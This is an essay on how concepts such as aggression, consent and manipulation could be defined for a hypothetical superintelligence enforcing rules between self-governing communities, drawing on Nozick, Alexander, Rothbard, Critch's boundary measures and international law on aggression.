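# Defining aggression, consent and manipulation for a superintelligence that enforces rules between communities

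## A superintelligence that enforces rules between communities

Several writers in political philosophy, and a few in the literature on artificial intelligence, have imagined a future in which people sort themselves into many self-governing communities, each with its own members, resources and rules, and a single power stops the communities from harming each other. A religious order, a free-market town and a commune without private property could then exist side by side without agreeing on the best way to live. In the AI version, that power is a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human or institution at nearly every intellectual task. This report calls it the enforcer. It applies a few framework rules to every community, which cover only how the community treats other communities and members who wish to leave.

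The wording of those few rules matters a great deal. It is unclear, for example, whether "Do not attack your neighbours" forbids one community from buying up the land around another, or from sending it films, doctors and preachers. Any such rule depends on the meaning of aggression, harm, coercion, consent and manipulation, which philosophers and lawyers have argued over for centuries. A tireless enforcer that no community could defeat would apply whichever definitions its makers gave it.

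### Nozick's framework for utopia

The usual starting point is the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, spends most of the book defending a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last chapter he tries to justify the same state by asking what the best society would be like. He lists very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and finds it unbelievable that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He concludes that utopia has to be a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of every sort, and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anybody else.

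He has a second argument for readers who still believe in one best society. He argues that people are too complicated for anyone to work out such a society by thought alone, a method he calls a design device. He prefers a filter device, in which people try out many communities and abandon or amend the ones they dislike, and the survivors set a higher standard for later attempts. The filter works only if each community has to win and keep its members' voluntary support, so a community that holds people by force undermines the filter as well as wronging its members.

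In Nozick's sketch, a community may impose almost any rule on its members, including book bans, regulation of sex or equal sharing with no opt-out. A central authority keeps communities from invading each other and seizing "their persons or assets", settles disputes that the parties cannot settle peacefully, and enforces the individual's right to leave. Nozick admits that even these few tasks raise hard cases. A member may want to leave after the community has paid for her training on the understanding that she would work there, or leaving may mean abandoning a family or escaping a punishment. Children must learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may have moved specifically to keep that knowledge from them. Nozick says that the principles will be complicated but does not supply them, and he does not explain how anyone would control an authority strong enough to carry out these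 tasks.

He sorts utopians by what they want for other people. Imperialistic utopians are ready to force everyone into one pattern of community. Missionary utopians also want everyone in one pattern, but would use only persuasion. Existential utopians want their own pattern to exist and be open to those who like it, and they do not mind how other communities live.

Nozick's framework suits existential utopians perfectly but excludes imperialistic ones, because they propose to use force. Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia* specifies that the framework forbids only imperialistic behaviour. A community may believe that it ought to rule the world, and run its own affairs on that belief, as long as it does not act on it towards other communities. Bader also shows that Nozick needs no moral premise to rule out force. In Nozick's model, a community counts as utopian when it is stable, meaning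 that no member can think of another community that he would rather belong to and believes would last. If members stay because someone would stop them from leaving, the community's stability is no evidence of how good they think it is. A framework in which every community could be utopian for its own members therefore has to rule out holding people by force.

Missionaries are harder to classify. Nozick expects them to support the framework, though without much enthusiasm for the diversity it allows, because they regard "fully voluntary adherence" to their pattern of community as crucial. He does not say what makes adherence fully voluntary. He also rejects some obvious safeguards, saying that the wider society may not impose waiting periods or compulsory information on people invited to join a new community.

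The stability test doesn't help with the missing definition, because it checks only whether people's preferences match their community at a given moment and ignores how they came by those preferences. Bader points out that a community could pass by brainwashing its malcontents until they liked it, or even by killing them, since the test counts only the living. Nozick's theory of rights, set out earlier in the book, would certainly condemn the killing, but Bader is examining the utopia argument on its own. Nozick meant the chapter to stand without that theory, and without it the test doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded to like their community from people who were brainwashed.

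On Bader's reading, Nozick's theory of rights and his utopia argument define coercion differently. Suppose a man signs a contract to stay in a community for ten years and changes his mind after two. Under the theory of rights, the community may hold him to the contract, and this isn't coercion because he agreed to it. But keeping him there is coercion under the utopia argument, because he now wants to leave. An enforcer told to follow both would have contradictory instructions about whether to let him go.

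Nozick says that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas takes up that claim in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* (2012), whose title suggests that he thinks the attempt fails. Bader gives detailed reasons to doubt Nozick's claim. Even without being forced, people may stay in communities they would like to leave because moving costs too much, nobody wants to go first, they wrongly believe that the better place will collapse, or they lack the willpower. Each of these produces the same false stability as force. If the authority's job is to prevent false stability, it may have to pay for moves and correct false beliefs, which is more than a minimal state does. Bader thinks that whether it should do so depends on how common such traps are and what it would cost to remove them. Each duty added to an enforcer also needs another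 definition, because someone has to decide how false a belief, or how expensive a move, must be to justify intervention.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas describes a free society as a collection of separate associations that tolerate each other, many of them illiberal inside. Its basic liberty is the freedom to associate and therefore to leave. No single authority created this order and none controls it. A world with one unbeatable enforcer would be very different, even if it kept the separate communities.

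### Alexander's archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander did give a superintelligence this role. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) begins with the difficulty of deciding what counts as harm under liberalism, which lets people do as they like so long as they harm nobody. Under what he calls the strict principle of harm, government may act only against violence and theft. Under the loose principle, it may also act against indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising, hate speech or the slow loss of trust in a neighbourhood.

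He can accept neither principle for a whole society. The strict one ignores real effects. If more people smoke where there are cigarette billboards, it is a weak reply to say that each of them chose to. The loose one restarts the fight between factions, because anyone can claim that what he dislikes damages society in the long run. One side says that gay marriage will spread disease, the other says that religious schools will lead to hate crimes, and such arguments never end. He thinks religious toleration worked because Catholics and Protestants could live together without first settling who was right.

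Alexander's solution is a thought experiment in which a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Each island picks its own rules. The wizard also sets up a united government, UniGov, over all the islands. Its first task is to stop wars, using an army to which every community contributes. It also deals with externalities, the harms that one community's conduct imposes on others, as when carbon emissions from some islands threaten to flood the rest. It blocks unwanted media, on the principle that each community decides how much outside information it receives. Anyone who wants to leave an island can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. Alexander considers children UniGov's most important concern, and it protects them with strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class about the other islands.

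UniGov also taxes opportunistic moves. Some parents will settle on an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children are grown and leave others to pay. UniGov would charge these parents a higher tax rate after they move. Alexander notes that if the money went back to the old community, a lesbian who fled a fundamentalist island would be supporting the people who oppressed her, so he suggests that UniGov might keep it.

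He likens the result to Nozick's utopia and says that, apart from children and taxes, UniGov only keeps communities from using force on each other. This is inconsistent with his own list, which includes carbon dioxide and a television programme, neither of which is force in any ordinary sense. He had left each island to adopt or reject the loose principle, but UniGov now applies it to everyone.

Alexander has a partial answer for media. UniGov only has to establish whether the receiving community refused a film, which is much easier than establishing whether the film is harmful. But somebody has to speak for the community, and its members may disagree. UniGov has no such shortcut for carbon and must judge how much damage is too much. Alexander presents the archipelago as a pure case against which to compare existing societies, not as a practical plan.

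### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Nozick's authority is a human institution, and so is UniGov once the wizard has set it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the safety of advanced AI, described a version without human officials in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In this scenario, a superintelligence underlies the physical world roughly as an operating system underlies the programs on a machine. People do what they like, but if someone tries to do something forbidden to another person, the act is blocked and they get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error.

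Yudkowsky presented this as a prediction, not as a design goal for programmers. He thought a benevolent superintelligence might well settle on such an arrangement, partly because an unguarded world gives some aggressor repeated chances to attack. Whether the superintelligence chooses the arrangement or people build it in affects who writes the rules. A superintelligence that works out the arrangement for itself presumably also works out what "forbidden" means, whereas people who install it have to define the word before they have seen most of the cases.

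The Sysop also changes the effect of a definition, because any act defined as forbidden fails. Police miss some offences and arrive late at most of the others, and a court can then decide that the law was never meant to cover what happened. Under the Sysop, nobody can break a rule, explain why and be forgiven.

### From a rule to a decision

Two imaginary communities illustrate the problem. Community A wants to expand, or to convert others to its way of life, while Community B wants to stay as it is. A's members may sincerely believe they have found the best way to live and that it would be selfish to keep it to themselves. They have also studied the framework rules carefully.

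Suppose that a third of B's young adults move to A in one winter. To apply a rule, the enforcer must first detect the event, which is easy here because migrants are easy to count. It must then classify the event. The young adults may be exercising their right to leave, which the enforcer exists to protect, or they may be leaving because of a campaign of manipulation, which it may exist to prevent. Next, it must attribute the event to A's government, to a few enthusiasts in A acting on their own, or to B's elders for making life in B unbearable. Finally, it must choose a remedy, which might be to do nothing, bar A's recruiters from B, or make A pay compensation.

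Superintelligence helps more with some of these steps than with others. Detection and much of attribution are matters of fact, so better instruments and inference improve them, though the enforcer still needs a rule about when a government is responsible for what its citizens do. Classification depends on what the rule means, which more surveillance will not settle. Even if the enforcer knew every conversation that took place that winter, it might still not know whether a free house for each newcomer counts as a generous welcome or an improper inducement.

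A poor choice of remedy can undo good work at the other steps. Yudkowsky's Sysop blocks the act, whereas Alexander's UniGov, in a comically exaggerated example, burns the city of any community that coerces a member into staying. Fines, compensation and orders to stop fall between these two. If the penalty for improper recruiting is a payment to B, and A is rich, A may decide to pay it and keep recruiting B's young people.

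A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids acts that do nothing to defeat its purpose, and under-inclusive if it permits acts that defeat its purpose as surely as the forbidden ones would. The same rule can be both. Suppose the rule "no one may enter another community's territory without its permission" is meant to protect B from a takeover. It forbids a doctor from A from running across the border to pull a drowning child out of a river. It doesn't forbid A's dam further up the same river, A's broadcasts, or A's purchase of houses in B through local agents.

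Correcting a rule that forbids too little tends to make it forbid too much, and vice versa. Adding "or influence it from outside" makes the rule cover the broadcasts, but also a letter from a sister who moved away. Nozick makes the general point in discussing how people choose among communities. He says nobody can program a filter in advance to reject "all and only what should be rejected", so people will have to judge particular cases. Human legal systems leave room for such judgment because police officers can overlook offences, prosecutors can drop charges and juries can acquit. An enforcer that stops every violation it recognises leaves no such room unless its makers build it in.

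People are also more likely to report a rule that covers too much than one that covers too little. The doctor and the sister will complain if a rule is too broad, and somebody may then amend it. But community A is best placed to notice that a rule is too narrow, and it has a strong incentive not to tell anyone.

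## Aggression as crossing a boundary without permission

One of the shortest proposed framework rules is a ban on aggression. Libertarians, who want the state to do little beyond protecting people and their property, call it the non-aggression principle. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, the economist Murray Rothbard (1982) defended a strict version, in which the law should forbid an act only if it invades another's person or "just property", and the invasion must be concrete and physical.

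Rothbard distrusted the word "harm" because people can harm each other without invading anyone's person or property. If Jim is about to marry Susan and Bob wins her away, Bob harms Jim badly. A shopkeeper who sells a better razor blade harms the one who sold the old kind. Rothbard says people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, which depends on what others choose to pay for it. He would abolish defamation law for a similar reason, since a reputation exists only in other people's minds. He counts a threat as aggression only if an overt act makes an attack look imminent.

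This rule would be easy for the enforcer to apply, but it permits most of what B fears. A may broadcast, preach, undercut B's farmers on price and charm away B's young adults as Bob charmed Susan. Rothbard also holds that only individuals act, and that nobody should be liable for an act he neither committed nor ordered. A's government would therefore not be liable for a raid by its supporters unless it had ordered the raid.

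### Who owns the field

The rule depends on the word "just". Rothbard explains the word in a footnote about a stolen watch. Months after the theft, the victim meets the thief and grabs the watch back. The victim has used force first in that encounter, but he isn't the aggressor, because the watch was still his.

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski uses this dependence as an objection to the principle. He describes a man who walks across an empty field until a stranger jumps out of the bushes and clubs him. The stranger looks like the aggressor. But if he owns the field and never let the walker in, the libertarian has to say that the walker aggressed first. "Aggression" here means a violation of property rights, so nobody can identify it by watching who hits whom.

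Critics often call the non-aggression principle circular, and it would be if its defenders also defined property as whatever nobody may take by aggression. Rothbard avoids the circle with a separate theory of ownership, in which everyone owns his own body and whatever unowned resources he is first to use. Zwolinski makes the stronger objection that this theory of ownership then determines nearly everything that counts as aggression. Christmas (2019), in *Rescuing the Libertarian Non-Aggression Principle*, replies that property and non-aggression both rest on a commitment to non-interference. But it is hard to see how that commitment settles who may use a field. If two people want to plant different crops in it, each interferes with the other, and something else has to decide which of them should give way.

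Ownership of land is the weakest part of the theory, as some libertarians admit. The economist David Friedman points out in *The Machinery of Freedom* that a man who clears a piece of forest makes it more valuable, but that this doesn't explain how he gains the right to stop others from walking across it, as they could before. Friedman thinks the gap matters little in practice because land and other unproduced resources supply only a small part of a modern society's income. His argument is less reassuring for communities, since most of them need land to live on.

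Suppose that B's founders drove the great-grandparents of A's members out of a valley, and A now marches in to take it back. A is the aggressor if its old title has lapsed, but if the title is still valid, A is recovering its own property and B commits aggression by resisting. To decide, the enforcer needs a register of who owned what on some starting date and a rule about wrongs committed before then. The rule "do not aggress" includes neither. Communities that want to expand will also have a reason to search history for claims to other communities' land.

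### Light, breath and other small crossings

Even with a perfect register, the enforcer has to know what counts as crossing a boundary. Friedman begins with a thousand-megawatt laser fired at a neighbour's front door, which plainly violates the neighbour's rights. Then he turns the beam down to the brightness of a torch. If an owner has an absolute right to control his land, the intensity makes no difference, and he may also forbid his neighbour to strike any match he can see, because seeing the flame means some of its photons have landed on his property. Carbon dioxide raises the same difficulty. It is a pollutant that people breathe out, so if nobody may put a single molecule on another's land, everyone needs the neighbours' permission to exhale.

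An obvious fix is to count only significant crossings as aggression. Friedman asks who decides which crossings are significant. If the owner decides, he can still forbid lighting the match. If someone else decides by looking at the damage, the rule no longer simply bans crossings, and its defenders must judge rules by their consequences, which they had hoped to avoid.

Rothbard says a crossing invades property only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment, and he makes the owner's senses the test. Visible smoke and foul smells are invasions in themselves. Radio waves, which cross everybody's land all the time, are not, and neither are low-level radiation and invisible gases, unless the victim proves beyond reasonable doubt that they did harm. Rothbard also considers prior use, so an airport that was noisy before anyone lived nearby has earned the right to keep making that much noise,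 but no more.

The answer works for breath and radio but not for Friedman's match, since a neighbour who complains about the light can see it. Rothbard might treat light as he treats noise, of which he forbids only the "excessive" kind "however vague the concept", but then the verdict would depend on a vague term. His test also favours a careful attacker. If A released an odourless gas that made B's people docile, B's people would have to prove its effects before anyone could stop it. A superintelligence could prove such effects far more easily than a human court, so this part of Rothbard's scheme would work better under such an enforcer than it does today. But the superintelligence would still be enforcing a ban on harm, which is the idea Rothbard set out to replace.

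The economist Gene Callahan made a different complaint, that Rothbard had forgotten value is subjective. *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015) quotes this complaint and criticizes Callahan. The complaint has some force, because earlier in his own article Rothbard insists that costs are subjective and describes a farmer who loves his orchard far beyond its market price. A man who dreads radio waves also bears a subjective cost, which the test of the senses leaves out.

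Other philosophers have tried to excuse small crossings directly. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses David Sobel's suggestion that infringing someone's rights might be permissible if it produces, say, twenty times as much social gain as harm. Nicola Mulkeen objects that this would permit terrible injuries to a few people whenever enough others gained. The article replies that the rule could be limited to trivial crossings. That works only if both sides agree on which crossings are trivial, and the man who dreads his neighbour's lamp does not consider its light trivial.

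Mulkeen's solution is that people are not responsible for a crossing when they had no reasonable alternative. Everyone must breathe, eat and keep warm, and no one can do so without releasing carbon dioxide and germs. She extends the excuse to whatever people need for a normal life, and the article notes that "normal" here depends largely on social convention. That may be good enough within one society, but it is much less useful between communities. Suppose B has given up electric light for religious reasons, and A builds a town whose glow hides the stars B prays under. The street lamps are normal by A's conventions but an outrage by B's.

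Schmidtz (2018), in *Property*, notes that easements, nuisance law and zoning have always limited the owner's right to exclude others in the Anglo-American tradition. The philosopher Michael Huemer takes a moderate view, set out in Econlib (2014), that some broad features of property are natural but conventions or laws have to settle the details. This seems right, so somebody must write a schedule of permitted light, noise and smoke for the enforcer. Nozick would allow some crossings if the person who crosses pays compensation. That would add prices to the schedule, but somebody would still have to decide what goes on it.

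Zwolinski also objects that an absolute ban on aggression forbids scratching one person's finger to save the world, and that it seems to allow fraud, since a dealer who sells a fake Renoir as real has used no force. Rothbard's article suggests a reply to the fraud objection, because he exempts lies from the law only if they break no contract to transfer property. The dealer's lie breaks one, since the buyer agreed to pay for a real Renoir. But this reply doesn't cover a recruiter from A who lies about how happy everyone is there. A young woman from B who believes him and moves has signed over no property, so on this account she has no complaint.

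The Mises Institute defends the principle and maintains that none of these objections holds up. Lester, in *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, says that merely possible and unlikely counterexamples are irrelevant. This defence is reasonable for a maxim of ordinary life, but weaker for a rule that A's lawyers are paid to study, because an unlikely case becomes likely once somebody can profit from bringing it about.

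Zwolinski has since softened his position. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), he wrote that he would not reject the principle, but that a libertarian theory can't be based on it. In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), he defends a moderate version that drops the absolute ban. This version works for the scratched finger and the match. But an enforcer that treats aggression as usually wrong has to weigh each case, and the principle includes no method for doing so.

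### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define a boundary without mentioning ownership. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, speculates that very different creatures could agree on a norm of respecting boundaries, because information theory can describe a boundary without referring to anyone's particular tastes. He suspects that a theorem supports this. If he is right, the enforcer could detect a crossing without first deciding who deserves what.

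His definition divides the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system. For community B it might include the members' deliberations, the council's records and the grain in the stores.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as B's envoys and exports. This A has nothing to do with community A.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mainly controls, such as B's radio receivers and the reports of its border guards.
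- E, the environment, is everything else, including community A.

Influence should enter through P and leave through the active boundary. Critch measures how much takes another route by using mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, when one already knows Z. His two measures are:

Infiltration = Agg I( V(t+1), A(t+1) ; E(t) | V(t), A(t), P(t) )

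Exfiltration = Agg I( P(t+1), E(t+1) ; V(t) | A(t), P(t), E(t) )

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values over time, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration means that something outside reaches B without passing through P. Suppose an observer knows everything about B's inside and its boundary at this moment. If also observing the outside world would help them predict what B does next, infiltration is occurring. Exfiltration is the reverse, as when a spy reads the council's thoughts without the council announcing them.

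Critch also needs an equivalent of permission. He describes a system by its decision rule, which gives the probabilities of what the system does next, given the state of V, A and P. When two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA, each crosses the other's boundary. Critch says Alex does not violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's decision rule keeps working and leads Bailey to open its membrane.

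This is a weak kind of permission. Critch's decision rule describes how a system behaves, and he is explicit that a rule can fit a system well whether or not the system decides well. Suppose A parades its army every autumn on a hill that B's council can see, and every autumn for years the council has sent A a cartload of silver. Most people would call this extortion, but by Critch's test there has been no violation, because the payment follows B's rule and the rule survives to operate next autumn.

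### A decision of one bit

In the simplest case, B makes one decision, either 0 or 1, and its own rule always gives 0. But with probability q, a device planted by community A overwrites that decision with an outside bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Write h(x) for the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event that has probability x:

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

B's decision comes out as 1 only if the device acts and the outside bit is 1, which has probability q/2. An observer who can't see the outside bit is therefore uncertain by h(q/2). Now let him see it. If it is 0, the decision will certainly be 0. If it is 1, the decision will be 1 with probability q, and his uncertainty is h(q). Each case happens half the time, so his remaining uncertainty averages h(q)/2. The difference is the infiltration:

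Infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2

When the device always acts, q is 1 and the infiltration is 1 bit, the most a single yes-or-no decision can carry. At q = 0.5 it is about 0.31 bits, and at q = 0.1 it is about 0.05 bits. The measure correctly gives zero when the device never acts.

The infiltration measure also gives zero in some cases where it shouldn't. Suppose community A removes the device and broadcasts to B instead, and B's members believe whatever they hear on the radio. The broadcast then completely determines the decision. But it arrives through P, and in the formula the observer already knows the state of P, so he learns nothing more by looking at the outside world. The infiltration is therefore zero whether the broadcast was an honest weather report or a skilful lie. The measure cannot detect manipulation through ordinary channels, however one defines manipulation.

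A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's idea, made much the same objection in the comments, saying it is little comfort to know that an attacker can take over your mind only through your eyes and ears. The reader suggested that if a superintelligent environment did not filter its messages for safety, the only responsible course might be to take in nothing for a very long time. Alexander's UniGov offers its islands a milder form of this by blocking media they don't want.

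The device can also go undetected if it is reliable enough. If it overwrites B's decision with a 1 every time, the outside bit never varies, so observing it gives no information. The infiltration then falls from 1 bit to zero, even though A's control is now total. An enforcer could correct for this by calculating over hypothetical histories in which A behaves differently, but someone would have to choose those histories.

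Friedman's question about significance also applies here. No person is perfectly sealed off from outside influence, so the enforcer needs a threshold above zero. *Formalizing «Boundaries»* gives the example of airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control. Bits are a poor guide to where the threshold should be, because whether to surrender and whether to paint the town hall green are each worth one bit. The method of combining the values across time steps also matters, and Critch leaves it open. If A takes over B's decision once in a thousand time steps, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits, the same as for a constant leak of 0.001 bits per step. Using the maximum distinguishes the two cases but ignores how long the leak lasts.

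### Whether agents have such boundaries

Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system, the inside, from another, the outside. Once you know the values of those variables, learning about the inside doesn't help you predict the outside, and vice versa. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that agents cannot have boundaries of this kind.

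The world can be modeled as a graph with a node for what is happening at each place and time. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these nodes. It can easily be drawn around something that stays still or moves on a known schedule. But an agent's path depends on what it meets, so no fixed set of places and times will contain all of the agent and only the agent. The model could instead use nodes that follow the agent, such as "the temperature of its skin, wherever it is", but anyone who can build that model already knows where the agent is and doesn't need the blanket to find it.

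Demski later withdrew the argument, crediting a comment from John Wentworth, another writer on the theory of agents. Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes in the graph. It can be any variable that separates inside from outside, even one that is very hard to calculate from the underlying physics, such as skin temperature. Demski accepted that Eisenstat's argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

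The withdrawal does not fully solve Critch's problem. He wants to say that influence enters through P and leaves through the active boundary. That is a causal claim, and Demski observed that Wentworth's more general blankets do not automatically support such claims. Wentworth granted that the simple version does not fully account for where the agent is. Demski also points out that Critch's construction is approximate and therefore not strictly a Markov blanket. So there is no proof that the project must fail, but the enforcer would still need a way to find B before it could measure what had crossed into it. B's location is not obvious, since its traders travel, some of its members live abroad, and a few of its houses may belong to people in A.

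### The community and its member

There may also be several correct answers to where a boundary lies. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary in living things. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, collects Critch's examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence and a national border, each of which can lie inside the next. Having a boundary does not by itself entitle something to protection, since a rock has a fairly clear one, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* remarks.

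Suppose a woman in B asks a friend in A for a book that B's council has banned, and the friend smuggles it in. If B is the system, this is a violation, because the book got past the border guards when B's decision rule was to keep it out. If the woman is the system, the book's arrival followed her decision rule, and the violation occurs when the council's men break into her room to burn it. We can calculate Critch's measure for either system, but the measure gives no basis for choosing between them.

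Either choice of unit has bad consequences. If the unit is B, everything that happens among its members is part of V, so the council can beat the woman without increasing the infiltration of B. If only individuals count, as Rothbard holds, the council has standing to object to the book only as a landowner or a party to a contract. B could then disappear as a community through many deliveries, each wanted by its recipient.

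Nozick and Alexander both let the community set its internal rules and let each member decide whether to stay. This protects a woman who has decided to leave. It protects her less before she decides, because Alexander's islands may also refuse outside media, and a banned book may be the only way she could learn that there is anywhere worth going.

Children make the division even harder. One reader of Critch's post asked when a baby, which starts with no boundary of its own, gets a full one, and suggested ten, fifteen and twenty as possible ages. If the woman with the book were instead a fourteen-year-old girl, the enforcer would have to set that age before it could decide whether the friend in A had helped her or attacked her family.

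## Aggression in international law, from Resolution 3314 to the Kampala amendments

International rules on aggression protect the boundaries of states, which have governments, territories and borders that mostly appear on maps. Even though states are simpler units than communities, governments took about fifty years to agree on what aggression is.

In 1933 the Soviet Union proposed that the aggressor should be whichever state first used armed force. Britain, the United States, Germany, Italy and others wanted an elastic definition that would take all the circumstances into account. The argument started again at the United Nations in 1950, and three special committees failed to settle it. A fourth succeeded after seven years of debate, and the UN General Assembly (1974) adopted its text, without a vote, as Resolution 3314. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, went through the text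 article by article in *The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression* and found it full of "deftly obscured clauses" that the drafters had needed in order to agree.

### Resolution 3314

Article 1 of Resolution 3314 defines aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. Many governments complained that economic exploitation and political coercion could destroy a country as surely as armed force, but they dropped the point to get an agreed definition. The drafters also left out threats of force, although the Charter forbids them. A state that surrenders to an ultimatum before anyone fires a shot has therefore suffered no aggression under Article 1. Ferencz notes that the Nuremberg judges had treated a threat of this kind as a crime against peace.

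Article 2 deals with the dispute of 1933. The Soviet side still wanted to condemn whoever struck first. The United States and Britain replied that it is often hard to tell who did, that motives matter, and that no state in the atomic age could wait passively for its own destruction. As a compromise, Article 2 makes the first use of armed force "in contravention of the Charter" prima facie evidence of aggression. The UN Security Council may still decide that there was no aggression, because of other circumstances or because the incident was too small. Some governments took "prima facie" to mean that the first user is the aggressor until somebody shows otherwise. Others, used to the common law, took it to mean only grounds for suspicion. According to Ferencz, the Council's five permanent members held at least three different views on several clauses of this article.

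The reference to the Charter also raises the problem that the word "just" raised for Rothbard. Like the man who grabs back his stolen watch, a state that uses force first can claim it was within its rights. Whoever applies Article 2 must already know which uses of force are lawful. Small and large states disagreed about how far self-defence goes, so the drafters left that question as it stood in the Charter.

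Article 3 lists acts that qualify as aggression:

- (a) invading, attacking or occupying another state's territory, or annexing it by force;
- (b) bombarding it, or using any weapons against it;
- (c) blockading its ports or coasts with armed forces;
- (d) attacking its land, sea or air forces, or its marine and air fleets;
- (e) keeping troops in a host country in breach of the agreement that let them in;
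- (f) letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third;
- (g) sending armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries whose attacks are as grave as the acts above, or "substantial involvement therein".

States argued at length over several items. Landlocked states wanted (c) to cover the closing of their routes to the sea. The international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression* that they got only a note in a committee's report saying that the definition did not justify closing such routes. Coastal states worried that (d) would make them aggressors if they acted against foreign fishing fleets, and a second note reassured them about their rights in their own waters.

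Item (g) was harder to agree on, because supporting rebels was one of the most common ways to overthrow a foreign government. Some states wanted to forbid all such support, while others wanted to keep helping liberation movements. Wilmshurst says they agreed once the text dropped organising and supporting armed groups and covered only "sending" them. Ferencz gives more weight to the final words about "substantial involvement", which were vague enough for every side to accept.

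The Security Council may decide that a listed act was not aggression, and Article 4 lets it treat unlisted acts as aggression. Each of its five permanent members can veto either decision. Ferencz compared the Council's role to a fox guarding a chicken coop, since the permanent members are the states most able to commit aggression.

Stone (1977), in *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression*, quotes a Soviet claim that the definition had deprived aggressors of their legal loopholes. But the drafters could leave so many phrases open because nobody was obliged to apply them. Wilmshurst (2008) found that the Security Council had rarely if ever used the definition as a guide. An enforcer would have to choose one meaning of "prima facie" the first time two communities exchanged fire. At least some of the governments that accepted the text would then find that this was not the meaning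 they had agreed to.

### Nicaragua and the control of proxies

The International Court of Justice applied item (g) in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. The court rejected the United States' claim that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua was allegedly arming.

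The Court separated armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones. Only an armed attack entitles other states to use force on the victim's behalf, and then only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. El Salvador did both too late, years after the American operations began. The Court accepted item (g) as part of customary law, so a state can commit an armed attack by sending irregulars, if the "scale and effects" of their operation go beyond a frontier incident. Giving rebels weapons or supplies is not an armed attack, so even if Nicaragua had armed the Salvadoran rebels, the United States would have had no right to respond with force.

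The Court then classified what the United States had done.

| American conduct | The Court's classification |
|---|---|
| Mining ports and attacking oil installations | Use of force |
| Arming and training the contras | Use of force and unlawful intervention |
| Giving the contras money | Unlawful intervention, but not in itself a use of force |
| Ending aid, cutting the sugar quota by 90 per cent, then banning all trade | Neither |

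Unlawful intervention is the category that matters most to B. The Court held that every state may choose its own political, economic, social and cultural system, and that another state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion to influence those choices. Conversion is an attempt to change such choices, so under this rule A could preach to B but not coerce it.

The Court said very little about what coercion is. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost of the lost aid at more than $36 million a year and of the lost sugar sales at $15 to $18 million. Its lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful on their own but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court answered in one sentence that it was unable to regard them as a breach. It did not explain why a trade ban aimed at changing a government's policies isn't coercion, although it had earlier quoted a resolution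 in which the American states reaffirmed a duty not to coerce each other by economic measures. Resolution 3314 doesn't cover trade bans either, since they involve no armed force. If A stopped selling B medicine until B admitted A's preachers, A would have a good case that it had violated neither the rule against intervention, as the Court applied it, nor the resolution.

Two of the Court's other findings would restrain A more. Humanitarian aid is lawful only if it is given to everyone in need without discrimination, so A could not run a clinic in B only for A's sympathisers. A government may invite outside help but its opponents may not, because otherwise any state could intervene anywhere by finding a faction to ask for it. This protects B from being taken over at the request of a few converts, but it also means that dissidents whom B's council mistreats can ask A only for humanitarian help.

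Nicaragua also wanted the Court to treat the contras' killings of civilians as acts of the United States. The Court refused, because even a decisive role in financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations would not be enough. Nicaragua would have to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the killings took place. The United States remained responsible for its own conduct, which included supplying a manual that recommended "neutralizing" judges and officials.

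In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state must finance, train or equip the group and also help to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, but it need not order any particular operation. The United States would probably have met this test for the contras if it had done everything that the International Court of Justice was prepared to assume. In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court kept its own test but left open whether the Tadić test might be suitable for deciding if a war is international.

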